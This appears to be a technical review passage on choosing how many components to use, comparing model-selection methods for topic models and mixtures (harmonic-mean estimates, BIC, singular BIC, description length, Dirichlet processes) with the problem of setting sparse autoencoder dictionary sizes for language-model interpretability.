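Griffiths and Steyvers (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, chose their number of topics without held-out data. They fixed the model's two prior settings, varied the number of topics, and compared the probability that each model gave to the whole collection of abstracts published in the journal PNAS from 1991 to 2001. This method, Bayesian model selection, can penalise extra topics because it averages over all the topics a model might have had, instead of using only the best-fitting ones. They point out that the result depends on the prior settings, since one value can lead to a few topics as broad as scientific disciplines and another to many topics for specific areas of research. *Identifying biological concepts from a protein-related corpus with a probabilistic topic model* used the same general approach on biomedical abstracts and settled on 300 topics.

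Griffiths and Steyvers estimated the probability with a harmonic mean. If $z$ is one assignment of topics to words, then

$$\frac{1}{P(w)} = \sum_z P(z \mid w)\,\frac{1}{P(w \mid z)}$$

One can estimate $P(w)$ by sampling many assignments $z$ from their distribution given the words, averaging $1/P(w \mid z)$ over them, and inverting the result. The identity behind this estimate is exact, but the average depends heavily on assignments that give the words low probability, which the sampler almost never draws.

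Suppose there are only two possible assignments. Assignment A has a prior probability of 0.01 and gives the words a probability of $10^{-3}$. Assignment B has a prior probability of 0.99 and gives them $10^{-9}$. The true $P(w)$ is then about $10^{-5}$. Given the words, B has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so about nine in ten runs of 1,000 samples never draw it and return $10^{-3}$, which is a hundred times too high. A run that draws B once returns about $10^{-6}$, which is ten times too low. Repeated runs can therefore agree and still be wrong, because most of them miss B.

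Wallach and colleagues tested the harmonic mean estimator on fifty held-out documents from each of five datasets, two of them artificial. They compared it with a slow method that is usually accurate, and gave both about the same computing time. The harmonic mean greatly overestimated the probability on all five datasets, because each estimate effectively depended on only one or a few samples. Two other methods were accurate and took much less computation. The one that did better on real text works through a document from left to right, repeatedly resampling the topics of the earlier words and averaging the probability of the next word. The experiment kept the number of topics fixed for each dataset, so it doesn't show how far the harmonic mean would shift a choice of $K$. However, Wallach and colleagues warn that inaccurate estimators can change the result of a model comparison.

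### Where the curve turns or flattens

With a reliable estimate of held-out fit, one can plot perplexity against $K$ and look for a minimum. If there is none, the usual choice is the $K$ where the curve flattens. *Unsupervised title and abstract screening for systematic review* did this for a collection of papers on parasitic worms. It tried 2 to 50 topics, found that three selection scores levelled off somewhere between 18 and 30, and used 20, though any number in that range would have been about as easy to defend.

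Whether the held-out fit curve has a best point depends on the type of model. Fu, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), fitted eight kinds of topic model to 119,480 Canadian newspaper articles and measured held-out fit with three-fold cross-validation. LDA did best with about 20 topics. Latent semantic analysis, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximate a table of word counts as closely as they can, kept improving as the number of components grew towards 1,000. An automatic search for the bend in the curve of component importance gave 669 components for latent semantic analysis and 698 for principal component analysis, far too many to read comfortably.

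An SAE minimises squared error too, and in this respect it resembles the last three methods more than it resembles LDA.

### Reconstruction error and the language model's loss

The direct counterpart of perplexity for an SAE is the FVU on held-out activations. The second common measure, the splice cost, is how much the language model's next-token loss on held-out text rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. It is a useful check on FVU because a small error in the wrong direction can greatly affect later layers, while a large one can be harmless.

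Researchers often rescale the splice cost into a figure called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. Some researchers use the mean activation instead of zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

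Differences between sizes tend to look small when measured by loss recovered, because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any SAE looks good in comparison. In one experiment on Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, the original loss was 3.19 and two SAEs had splice costs of 0.108 and 0.097. If zeroing the layer raised the loss to 10, their scores would be 98.4% and 98.6%, although the second SAE does about a tenth less damage. The splice cost is easier to interpret, since a cost of 0.108 multiplies the model's perplexity by $e^{0.108}$, an increase of about 11%.

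### Why larger dictionaries keep fitting better

Held-out error cannot reveal a best number of components $K$ when adding components never increases it. Principal component analysis is the simplest example. It reconstructs a data point from its projection onto the first $K$ components. Adding component $K+1$ enlarges the space to project onto, so the error on a point can only fall or stay the same, whether or not the point was in the training data.

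Nearly the same argument applies to an SAE with a fixed number of active latents. If the encoder always found the best code, adding a direction to the dictionary could never raise the error, because the encoder could leave it unused. Real encoders are imperfect and training is noisy, so a larger dictionary sometimes has a higher error, but this is weak evidence that it has more directions than the network has features.

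The tests also differ because a topic model in document completion predicts words it has not seen, while an SAE sees the whole activation before reconstructing it. Blei and colleagues considered it an unfair advantage that an older topic model refitted its topic proportions to each test document. Every SAE has a similar advantage, and a larger dictionary gives it more ways to fit the activation.

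LDA is different because its probabilities have to sum to one. A topic that captures a chance pattern in the training documents takes probability away from words that are more likely to appear in held-out documents, which lowers the held-out score. A useless latent in an SAE doesn't increase the squared error as long as it stays inactive.

So held-out FVU normally keeps falling as the dictionary grows, with diminishing returns and no best size. Looking for the point where the curve flattens doesn't help much either. On linear axes, a power law like the one Gao and colleagues fitted seems to bend, but the apparent bend moves to the right when the plot includes larger sizes.

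### When one direction holds most of the variance

FVU can also look far better than it should. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to enormous values in a few entries of a language model's activation vector. These values occur at a few token positions, often the first in a text. Attention heads attend heavily to these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. The enormous values stretch the data along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

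Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with $k = 64$. They used 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles and repeated most runs with three to five random seeds. The first principal component accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these layers.

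The total FVU is a weighted average of the error along PC1 and the error in all other directions. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

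For GPT-2, $w_1$ is about 0.97. A total FVU of 0.4%, which looks excellent, becomes $0.004 / 0.03 \approx 0.13$. The SAE has missed about 13% of the variance outside PC1, where nearly all of the interesting content should be. The measured values, which Delisle and Tan took from held-out text, are close to this:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
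| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Qwen is the most extreme case, with SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside PC1. Total FVU therefore understated the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. Excluding PC1 moves Qwen's SAE from the best in the table to the worst, a place that Gemma's holds when they are ranked by total FVU.

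For choosing a dictionary size, the correction matters less than these numbers suggest. At a given layer $w_1$ is the same for every size, so dividing by $1 - w_1$ leaves the ranking of sizes unchanged. What changes is how much the differences seem to matter. Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 dictionaries of half and double the standard size in a separate experiment:

| Dictionary size | Live latents | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
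|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,530 | 0.80% | 17.6% |
| 3,072 | 2,864 | 0.68% | 14.9% |
| 6,144 | 4,852 | 0.59% | 13.1% |

Outside PC1, the largest dictionary leaves a quarter less variance unexplained than the smallest. This difference is easy to miss in the total FVU, where the variance explained is 99.2%, 99.3% and 99.4%, and a reader might conclude that the smallest dictionary was good enough. The correction is also essential for any fixed threshold, such as "accept the smallest dictionary that explains 95% of the variance", and for comparing layers or models.

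### Why the most important latents failed to recur

The same direction distorts another popular measurement. To find the latents that matter most, researchers often set each latent to zero and record how much the language model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan found that, contrary to expectation, the latents ranked most important this way were less likely than random ones to reappear when training started from a different random seed. On GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

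The cause is that a TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 in endlessly many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (120, 0, 0). One latent along PC1 with activation 120 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with activation 100 each:

$$100 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 100 \times (0.6,\ {-0.8},\ 0) = (120,\ 0,\ 0)$$

Another training run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work just as well but have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with the first pair. Removing one latent from either pair also leaves the other's sideways component uncancelled, which damages the model badly and makes the removed latent look important. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such latents in each model, about 1% of the live latents. In the worst-affected models, these latents dominated the top of the ranking.

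An L1 penalty discourages this arrangement, because the pair's total activation is 200 and the single latent's is only 120. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%. Doubling the dictionary size did not change the number of these latents. Poor recurrence among the top latents is therefore a bad reason to change $m$ before dealing with PC1.

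Their main fix is to compute the PC1 direction from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the seven models where the problem appeared, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, recurrence changed much less and stayed between 44% and 68%, so the fix mostly changes which latents count as important.

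The fix also improved the fit. Error outside PC1 fell by 34% on Qwen and by 1–5% on the other models. On Qwen, the increase in the language model's loss from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction fell by 44%. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. The new SAEs get one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but when Delisle and Tan reduced $k$ to 63 to compensate in four models, most of the gain remained in each.

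For an existing dictionary, one can exclude from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removed at most 4% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 in the new ranking recurred.

Many public dictionaries need little correction, because their makers normalised the activations or dropped the extreme ones. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside PC1 is typically within about 5% of the total FVU. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total. For Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the total on unfiltered text, but almost equal to it after removing the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, as the training procedure did. The problem also varies by layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance, and the top latents recurred without a fix. Computing $w_1$ takes minutes and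 is worth doing before comparing sizes.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Even a corrected FVU measures only reconstruction. Testing whether a better score means better latents requires data whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such data on a much larger scale than earlier toy experiments. Its generator has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 are active in an average sample. A few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds of all the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent ("golden retriever" only with "dog") and siblings never appear together. Weaker random correlations link features across the hierarchies.

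They trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. They scored every SAE on the variance it explained and on two measures of how well it recovered the true features. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. The second treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects.

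Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time to fit whatever error remains, explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of the features. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, reconstructed poorly but recovered features best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels did better than any SAE, averaging 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features.

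Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more and become harder to tell apart. As the overlap grew, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, while the other SAEs explained less variance. The Matching Pursuit SAEs' more flexible encoder apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. Closing the amortisation gap with a better encoder can therefore improve FVU without improving the dictionary.

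The benchmark compares SAE designs that all have 4,096 latents, so it doesn't show how feature recovery changes with dictionary size. But a larger dictionary can fit the same activations more flexibly, and it can reduce the error without finding a feature, for example by storing a combination as in the earlier toy example. The benchmark's data are also likely to be easier for SAEs than a real network's activations, because every feature is a single direction by construction. If better fit doesn't guarantee better feature recovery even on these data, we can't assume that it does in a language model. Similarly, topic modellers found that people sometimes understood the topics of better-fitting models less well.

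### Ruling out sizes that are too small

Held-out fit is still useful for ruling out dictionaries that are too small. If replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions makes the model much worse, the dictionary is missing much of what the model computes, however neatly its latents are labeled.

How much damage is acceptable depends on the purpose, but comparing the loss with that of other models in the same family helps in judging it. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the untouched Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.97. With an SAE of 16,384 latents in one middle layer, the loss rose to 3.20, slightly worse than the 3.19 of the untouched Pythia-1.4B, which is about a fifth of the size. An SAE like this would be a poor basis for tracing circuits in the larger model, though it might be good enough for finding a few common concepts.

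Poor fit is a reason to reject a dictionary size only if size is the cause. Those SAEs trained on only 5 million distinct tokens, so more data might have helped as much as more latents. Allowing more active latents can also help. On GPT-2 with 3,072 latents, raising $k$ from 64 to 128 cut the error outside PC1 from 14.9% to 11.3%, a bigger improvement than doubling the dictionary gave. A size is clearly too small if, after full training at a high L0, splicing the SAE into the model still adds an unacceptable amount of loss, and if a larger dictionary trained under the same conditions does better by more than the spread between random seeds.

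A dictionary can pass this test and still be too small for rare concepts, because FVU averages over all tokens. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 10 million. Even if the SAE lost everything about a typical activation each time, FVU would rise by only about 0.0000001. Losing a thousand such concepts would raise it by about 0.0001, which is less than the gap between neighbouring sizes in the GPT-2 experiment. A user whose purpose involves rare concepts needs examples of them and a separate score for each.

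## Penalties, description length and priors that estimate the number

Held-out error rarely gives a reason to stop adding latents, so a stopping rule has to penalize them in some other way. Statisticians who fit mixtures and topic models have tried penalizing each parameter, counting the bits needed to describe the data, and inferring the number of components along with the other unknowns. These methods can recover the right number when the model's assumptions hold, but an SAE's assumptions hold only roughly, which makes the methods much less reliable for choosing its dictionary size.

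### AIC, BIC and the completed likelihood

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) start from the log-likelihood of the fitted model, $\log L$, and subtract a penalty that grows with the number of free parameters, $p$:

$$\text{AIC} = \log L - p, \qquad \text{BIC} = \log L - \frac{p}{2}\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, and the best $K$ is the one with the highest score. Many textbooks multiply both scores by −2 and choose the lowest. Adding a component to a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture adds three parameters: a weight, a mean and a variance. With 1,000 data points, the new component has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 3 to improve the AIC score and by more than 10.4 to improve the BIC score.

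BIC's penalty comes from an approximation to the marginal likelihood, which Griffiths and Steyvers estimated by sampling. AIC aims at good prediction instead, and this conflicts with reliably finding the true number of components. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) prove this for a simple family of Gaussian mixtures in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*. In that family, if a criterion reliably finds the true number of components, its worst-case error in estimating the density exceeds that of an AIC-like criterion by a factor that grows without limit.

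The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a charge for uncertainty about which component each point came from:

$$\text{ICL} = \text{BIC} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tau_{ik}\log\frac{1}{\tau_{ik}}$$

where $\tau_{ik}$ is the probability that point $i$ came from component $k$. A point that clearly belongs to one component costs nothing, and a point split evenly between two costs 0.69. Suppose the data contain one lopsided cluster that no single Gaussian fits well. BIC may cover it with two overlapping Gaussians, while ICL will often prefer one, because the overlap is expensive. ICL therefore counts separated clusters, which is often what people want from a mixture. Nguyen and Nguyen note that a published proof of consistency for a criterion of this kind relies on a condition that mixtures with surplus components can't meet. ICL has no obvious counterpart for SAEs, where several latents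 are supposed to be active on the same input and the encoder returns no probabilities.

### Where BIC's derivation breaks down

BIC's derivation assumes that the log-likelihood near its maximum looks like an upside-down bowl, falling in every direction. This means that the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply it falls, is positive definite. A mixture with a surplus component violates this assumption. If someone fits two Gaussians to data from one, the second can have a weight of zero and any mean, or both can have the same mean and variance and any weights. The log-likelihood is flat along these directions, so the usual penalty is too large because it counts parameters that don't affect the fit.

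BIC nevertheless finds the true number of components for many mixtures as the data grow. Keribin proved this in 2000 under strong conditions that involve up to five derivatives of the component density. Nguyen and Nguyen multiply the penalty by $(\log n)^{\epsilon}$ and prove the same result under much weaker conditions that don't involve derivatives. At $\epsilon = 0.02$ the extra factor is below 1.1 for any $n$ up to about $10^{50}$, so in practice the result supports ordinary BIC. The result still requires the data to come from a mixture of the assumed kind.

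LDA has the same flat directions, and it also has parameters for every document. For $J$ documents and a vocabulary of $I$ words, the parameter count is

$$p_K = J(K-1) + (I-1)K$$

In a collection of 11,387 abstracts with 1,796 distinct words and about 80 words per abstract, one more topic adds 13,182 parameters. Most of these are topic proportions, one for each abstract, including abstracts unrelated to the new topic. The BIC penalty for the extra topic would be about 90,000 nats (units of natural log-likelihood), or 0.1 nats per word of text.

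Drton and Plummer's singular BIC, from *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), replaces the penalty with one that allows for the flat directions:

$$\lambda \log n - (\mu - 1)\log\log n$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is at most $p/2$ and can be much smaller, and for LDA the penalty grows sublinearly with $K$. The singular BIC therefore selects more topics than BIC does. But $\lambda$ and $\mu$ depend on the true number of topics, which the user is trying to find. Drton and Plummer therefore average the penalty over all the smaller models that might be true, which requires solving a system of quadratic equations.

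### Recovering a known number of topics

Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of these criteria on topic models in *Choosing the Number of Topics in LDA Models*. They fitted LDA to three real collections, removed topics that were too similar to others, and built a simulation design from the remaining topics of each collection. The first design imitates 704 economics papers of about 3,000 words each, the second the 11,387 abstracts described above, and the third 50,000 short technology news items. They generated 1,000 artificial collections per design, fitted LDA to each with a range of $K$, and recorded which $K$ each criterion selected.

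Besides the singular BIC, they tested a criterion that minimises the average similarity between topics, one that maximises coherence (measured by how often a topic's top words occur in the same documents), and a goodness-of-fit statistic with no penalty for complexity. The table gives the average number of topics each criterion selected.

| Design | True K | Range tried | Singular BIC | Topic similarity | Coherence | Goodness of fit |
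|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics papers | 38 | 18–58 | 40.2 | 53.4 | 47.9 | 55.8 |
| Conference abstracts | 12 | 2–32 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 31.7 |
| Technology news | 70 | 50–90 | 65.4 | 63.5 | 79.5 | 88.0 |

The singular BIC came closest to the true number of topics in all three designs. Its estimate was within three topics of the truth in 88% of the economics collections and 99.9% of the collections of abstracts, but in only 36% of the news collections, where it tended to select too few. Selecting by goodness of fit gave nearly the largest number in the range every time, much as selecting by FVU would for an SAE.

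Bystrov and colleagues also matched the estimated topics to the true ones. On the economics papers, goodness of fit selected too large a $K$. The resulting model recovered every true topic, but about a third of its topics matched none of them. On the abstracts, coherence selected $K = 2$, which was too small. Both estimated topics matched true ones, but the model missed five sixths of the true topics.

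These conditions favour the singular BIC, since the texts came from an LDA model with well-separated topics. The comparison also left out ordinary BIC, AIC and held-out perplexity, so it doesn't show how much the correction for flat directions improved the result.

### What BIC would do to an SAE

Suppose an SAE on activations with 768 entries grows from 16,384 to 32,768 latents. Each new latent has 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and a bias, so the SAE gains about 25.2 million parameters. With a billion training tokens, the extra BIC penalty per token is

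$$\frac{25.2 \times 10^6}{2} \times \frac{\ln 10^9}{10^9} \approx 0.26 \text{ nats}$$

To compare this with the improvement in fit, we need a likelihood. The simplest treats the reconstruction errors as Gaussian, with the same variance in all 768 entries. If the squared error falls from $E_1$ to $E_2$, the log-likelihood per token then rises by

$$\frac{768}{2}\ln\frac{E_1}{E_2}$$

A 0.07% cut in squared error is enough to offset 0.26 nats. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts a cut of about 6% for this doubling at $k = 32$, roughly ninety times what BIC requires. Under the same law, each further doubling improves BIC until the dictionary has about two million latents. That is eight times the largest starting size suggested earlier, and it would leave only about 500 tokens per latent. AIC's penalty is ten times smaller than BIC's.

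The calculation makes several simplifications. The GPT-4 law may not suit a model with 768-entry activations. Real errors are larger in some directions than in others, and neighbouring tokens aren't independent. If a billion tokens carried only as much information as ten million independent ones, the required cut would rise to about 5%, and the first doubling would only just achieve it. An SAE also has flat directions, as a mixture does, so the full penalty is probably too high, which weakens the case for stopping.

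BIC's most serious omission is that it penalises the size of the dictionary but not the encoder's choice of latents on each token, even though a larger dictionary gives the encoder more combinations to choose from. At this scale BIC will nearly always favour more latents, so there is little point in computing it for an ordinary sweep of sizes.

### Counting the bits in a description

Description length is the number of bits needed to send a set of activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly, so the choice of latents adds to the total. Under the minimum description length principle, the best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits in total for a given accuracy.

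Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to SAEs. If each activation needs $B$ bits and naming one of $m$ latents needs $\log_2 m$ bits, the message for one token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

If 64 latents are active from a dictionary of 16,384 and each activation is stored in 8 bits, describing one input takes 64 × (14 + 8) = 1,408 bits, where 14 is the number of bits needed to identify a latent. In a dictionary of 131,072, identifying a latent takes 17 bits, so each active latent takes 25 bits in total. The larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it reaches the same error with an L0 below about 56.

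The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. The larger dictionary has 114,688 more directions, which take 1.4 billion bits at 768 entries per direction and 16 bits per entry. That is a negligible 1.4 bits per token over a billion tokens, but 141 bits per token over ten million. The formula also includes bits for the order in which the latents are listed, which carries no information. Naming 64 latents as an unordered set takes about 600 bits instead of 896. This shortens the whole message by a fifth but only lowers the break-even L0 from 56 to 54.

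Whether a real SAE passes this test depends on how its L0 can change. According to the GPT-4 scaling law, the dictionary of 131,072 would match the smaller one's error with about 17 active latents. The message would then take 425 bits, and the larger dictionary would easily pass. But an L0 of 17 is in the range where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix correlated features. Choosing the size by description length alone could therefore produce a compact dictionary of the wrong directions. It is safer to compare only SAEs whose L0 is above the jump in decoder similarity.

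Ayonrinde and colleagues compared a public SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes. The SAE had 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, and it needed 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per activation. Sending the 768 raw entries would take 5,376 bits. For the other extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits. Their own formula gives only about 2,000, which is still more than the SAE needs. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because it explains 93% of the variance while the extremes lose no information.

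Their experiment used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes and L0s to the same held-out error, reduced the precision of the activations to about 5 bits, and computed the description length from how often each latent took each value. This calculation is more accurate than the formula above because common latents can be identified with fewer bits than rare ones. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate size whose latents looked like pen strokes. Smaller dictionaries with a high L0 had latents for dots and fragments, and larger ones with a low L0 had latents that resembled whole digits from the training set.

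This result is encouraging because the optimum also looked like the most sensible decomposition. But it comes from one small dataset of simple images, where a large dictionary can nearly memorise the examples. A language model's activations are far more varied, and the shortest description may need a dictionary too large to train in practice.

Description length can also say when a combination deserves its own latent. Take two yes-or-no properties that each occur on 10% of tokens. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for the first property alone, the second alone and both together. Always using the three latents lowers L0, so a sparsity penalty prefers them. The description length depends on how often the properties coincide:

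| Tokens with both properties | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

If two properties are independent, a two-latent dictionary gives a slightly shorter description than one with an extra latent for their combination. The extra latent is justified when the properties are strongly correlated, because the combination is then common enough. This comparison follows the toy model of Ayonrinde and colleagues, which assumes that both dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well.

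An earlier experiment gives some reason to think that description length can find a true dictionary size when there is one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), researchers projected sparse artificial data into 32 dimensions, learned dictionaries of many sizes, and estimated the information needed to store each dictionary and its codes. Dictionaries with the correct number of directions gave the best trade-offs between error and information, which appeared as a "bounce" in the plot as the dictionary grew. The researchers suggested that a similar bounce in real activations would be significant evidence for real features, but they did not present one.

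The method needs an accuracy target, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found a sensible way to set one in *Structuring Sparsity*. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and measured when performance on tasks began to suffer. Classification and segmentation hardly changed until the variance explained fell to about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90%. They then included the remaining error in the description length, along with the dictionary and the codes, so that they could compare SAEs whose errors weren't exactly the same.

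That extra term can change which dictionary gives the shorter description. If the dictionaries of 16,384 and 131,072 latents both have an L0 of 64, the GPT-4 law predicts an error of 0.47 for the smaller and 0.37 for the larger. With 768 entries per activation and Gaussian errors, the lower error saves about 120 bits, but the longer names add 192, so the smaller dictionary gives the shorter description. With 4,096 entries, the saving would be about 650 bits and the larger dictionary would give the shorter description. Description length is useful for comparing trained SAEs, but the result depends on the accuracy target, the sparsity and the number of entries per activation.

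### Letting the model infer the number

Another approach is to let the number of components grow with the data. A Dirichlet-process mixture has infinitely many components, but any dataset uses only some of them. Its prior is equivalent to assigning data points to clusters one at a time. Each point joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of points already in it, or starts a new cluster with probability proportional to the concentration parameter $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about 10 for 10,000 points and 14 for a million. Fitting the model to the data updates this prior and gives a probability for each possible number of clusters.

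The hierarchical Dirichlet process extends this to topic models. It first draws one unlimited list of topics with overall weights, and each document then draws its own proportions over that list. The list is shared because no two documents would have a topic in common if each had a separate process. The user doesn't fix $K$, but still has to choose concentration parameters or priors for them, which influence how many topics appear.

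These models are good at estimating densities, but they don't necessarily find the right number of clusters. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, fitted a Dirichlet-process mixture whose components had exactly the right shape to data from a single normal distribution. As the amount of data grew, the posterior probability that there was one cluster fell to zero.

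The reason is that the prior gives tiny extra clusters too much probability. With $\alpha = 1$ and $n$ points, the prior probability that all points share one cluster is $1/n$. There are $n$ ways to set one point apart and keep the rest together, each with prior probability $(n-2)!/n!$, so their total is $1/(n-1)$, slightly more than $1/n$. The data do little to correct this, because giving one ordinary point its own cluster changes the likelihood by only a modest factor. These arrangements alone keep the posterior probability of one cluster from settling above 0.74. Arrangements that set apart two points, three points and so on add terms in proportion to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these terms grows without bound as $n$ increases, so the posterior probability of one cluster goes to zero.

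In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison proved that, for a wide range of component shapes, the posterior doesn't converge to the true number of components. Typical fits to data from four Gaussians had four main clusters and a few tiny ones. They regard using the model to estimate a finite number of components as a misuse, since it assumes infinitely many. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the theorem.

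When the component shape is right, putting a prior on $K$ in a finite mixture leads to the true number. Ascolani and Lijoi (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, show that a prior on $\alpha$ can also restore consistency for a class of finite mixtures, if the model learns $\alpha$ from the data.

The remedies fail when the assumed component shape is even slightly wrong. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied finite mixtures with a prior on $K$. They proved that if the true distribution isn't a finite mixture of the assumed components, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, the posterior probability of every particular $K$ goes to zero as the amount of data grows. This happens because of the wrong shape, not because of tiny clusters. With more data, the model has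 to match the true density more closely, and a fixed number of wrongly shaped components can only get so close, so the model keeps adding components.

In their simulations, the estimated number of components settled at two when they fitted a Gaussian mixture to data from two Gaussians. When they replaced the Gaussians with two Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails, the estimate kept rising as the sample grew from 50 to 10,000. Contaminating Gaussian data with only 1% of points from a Laplace distribution caused the same problem. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell groups with 100 cells, then exceeded it as they added more of the 3,008 cells in the dataset. Setting a maximum $K$ doesn't help, because the posterior typically concentrates at the maximum.

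BIC has a related weakness when the component shape is wrong. Nguyen and Nguyen show that, as the sample grows, any criterion whose penalty per observation shrinks to zero, as BIC's does, selects a $K$ that gives the best approximation among the candidates. If more components keep improving the approximation, it selects the largest candidate $K$. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) shows the effect in simulations at realistic sample sizes. With 225 units, a likelihood-ratio test that wrongly assumed normal errors chose four components instead of the true three more often than a test that assumed the correct error distribution.

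### Dictionaries that learn their own size

The same idea could in principle apply to an SAE, by starting with more latents than necessary and charging for each one that the SAE uses. Two works on dictionary learning, the older family of methods to which SAEs belong, take this approach. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) and *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) add a term for each direction's largest activation anywhere in the dataset. In the later work the objective is

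$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 + \lambda_1\|R\|_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\|r_j\|_\infty$$

Here $X$ holds the data, $R$ holds all the activations, and $r_j$ lists the activations of direction $j$ across the dataset. An unused direction adds nothing to the last term. Once a direction has a large activation on one example, using it on others adds nothing more to that term, so the objective favors reusing a few directions. Both works interpret the term as the length of the model's description.

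Neither method is an SAE, and applying the penalty to one would take some work. Each step of SAE training uses a few thousand tokens, while the penalty depends on the largest activation over the whole dataset. The user would also have to set the weight of the penalty relative to the error instead of choosing $m$.

Gao and colleagues kept most latents alive just by changing the training, so the number of live latents in an ordinary SAE depends largely on how training goes. That number can't replace such a penalty, which would remove a latent when its benefit is smaller than the penalty it adds.

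### What a true number would mean

A true number of components exists when the data come from a mixture of the assumed kind, as in the simulations of Bystrov and colleagues. Real texts don't come from LDA, and activations probably don't come from a sum of independent, fixed directions. In such cases, the number depends on what the model counts as one component.

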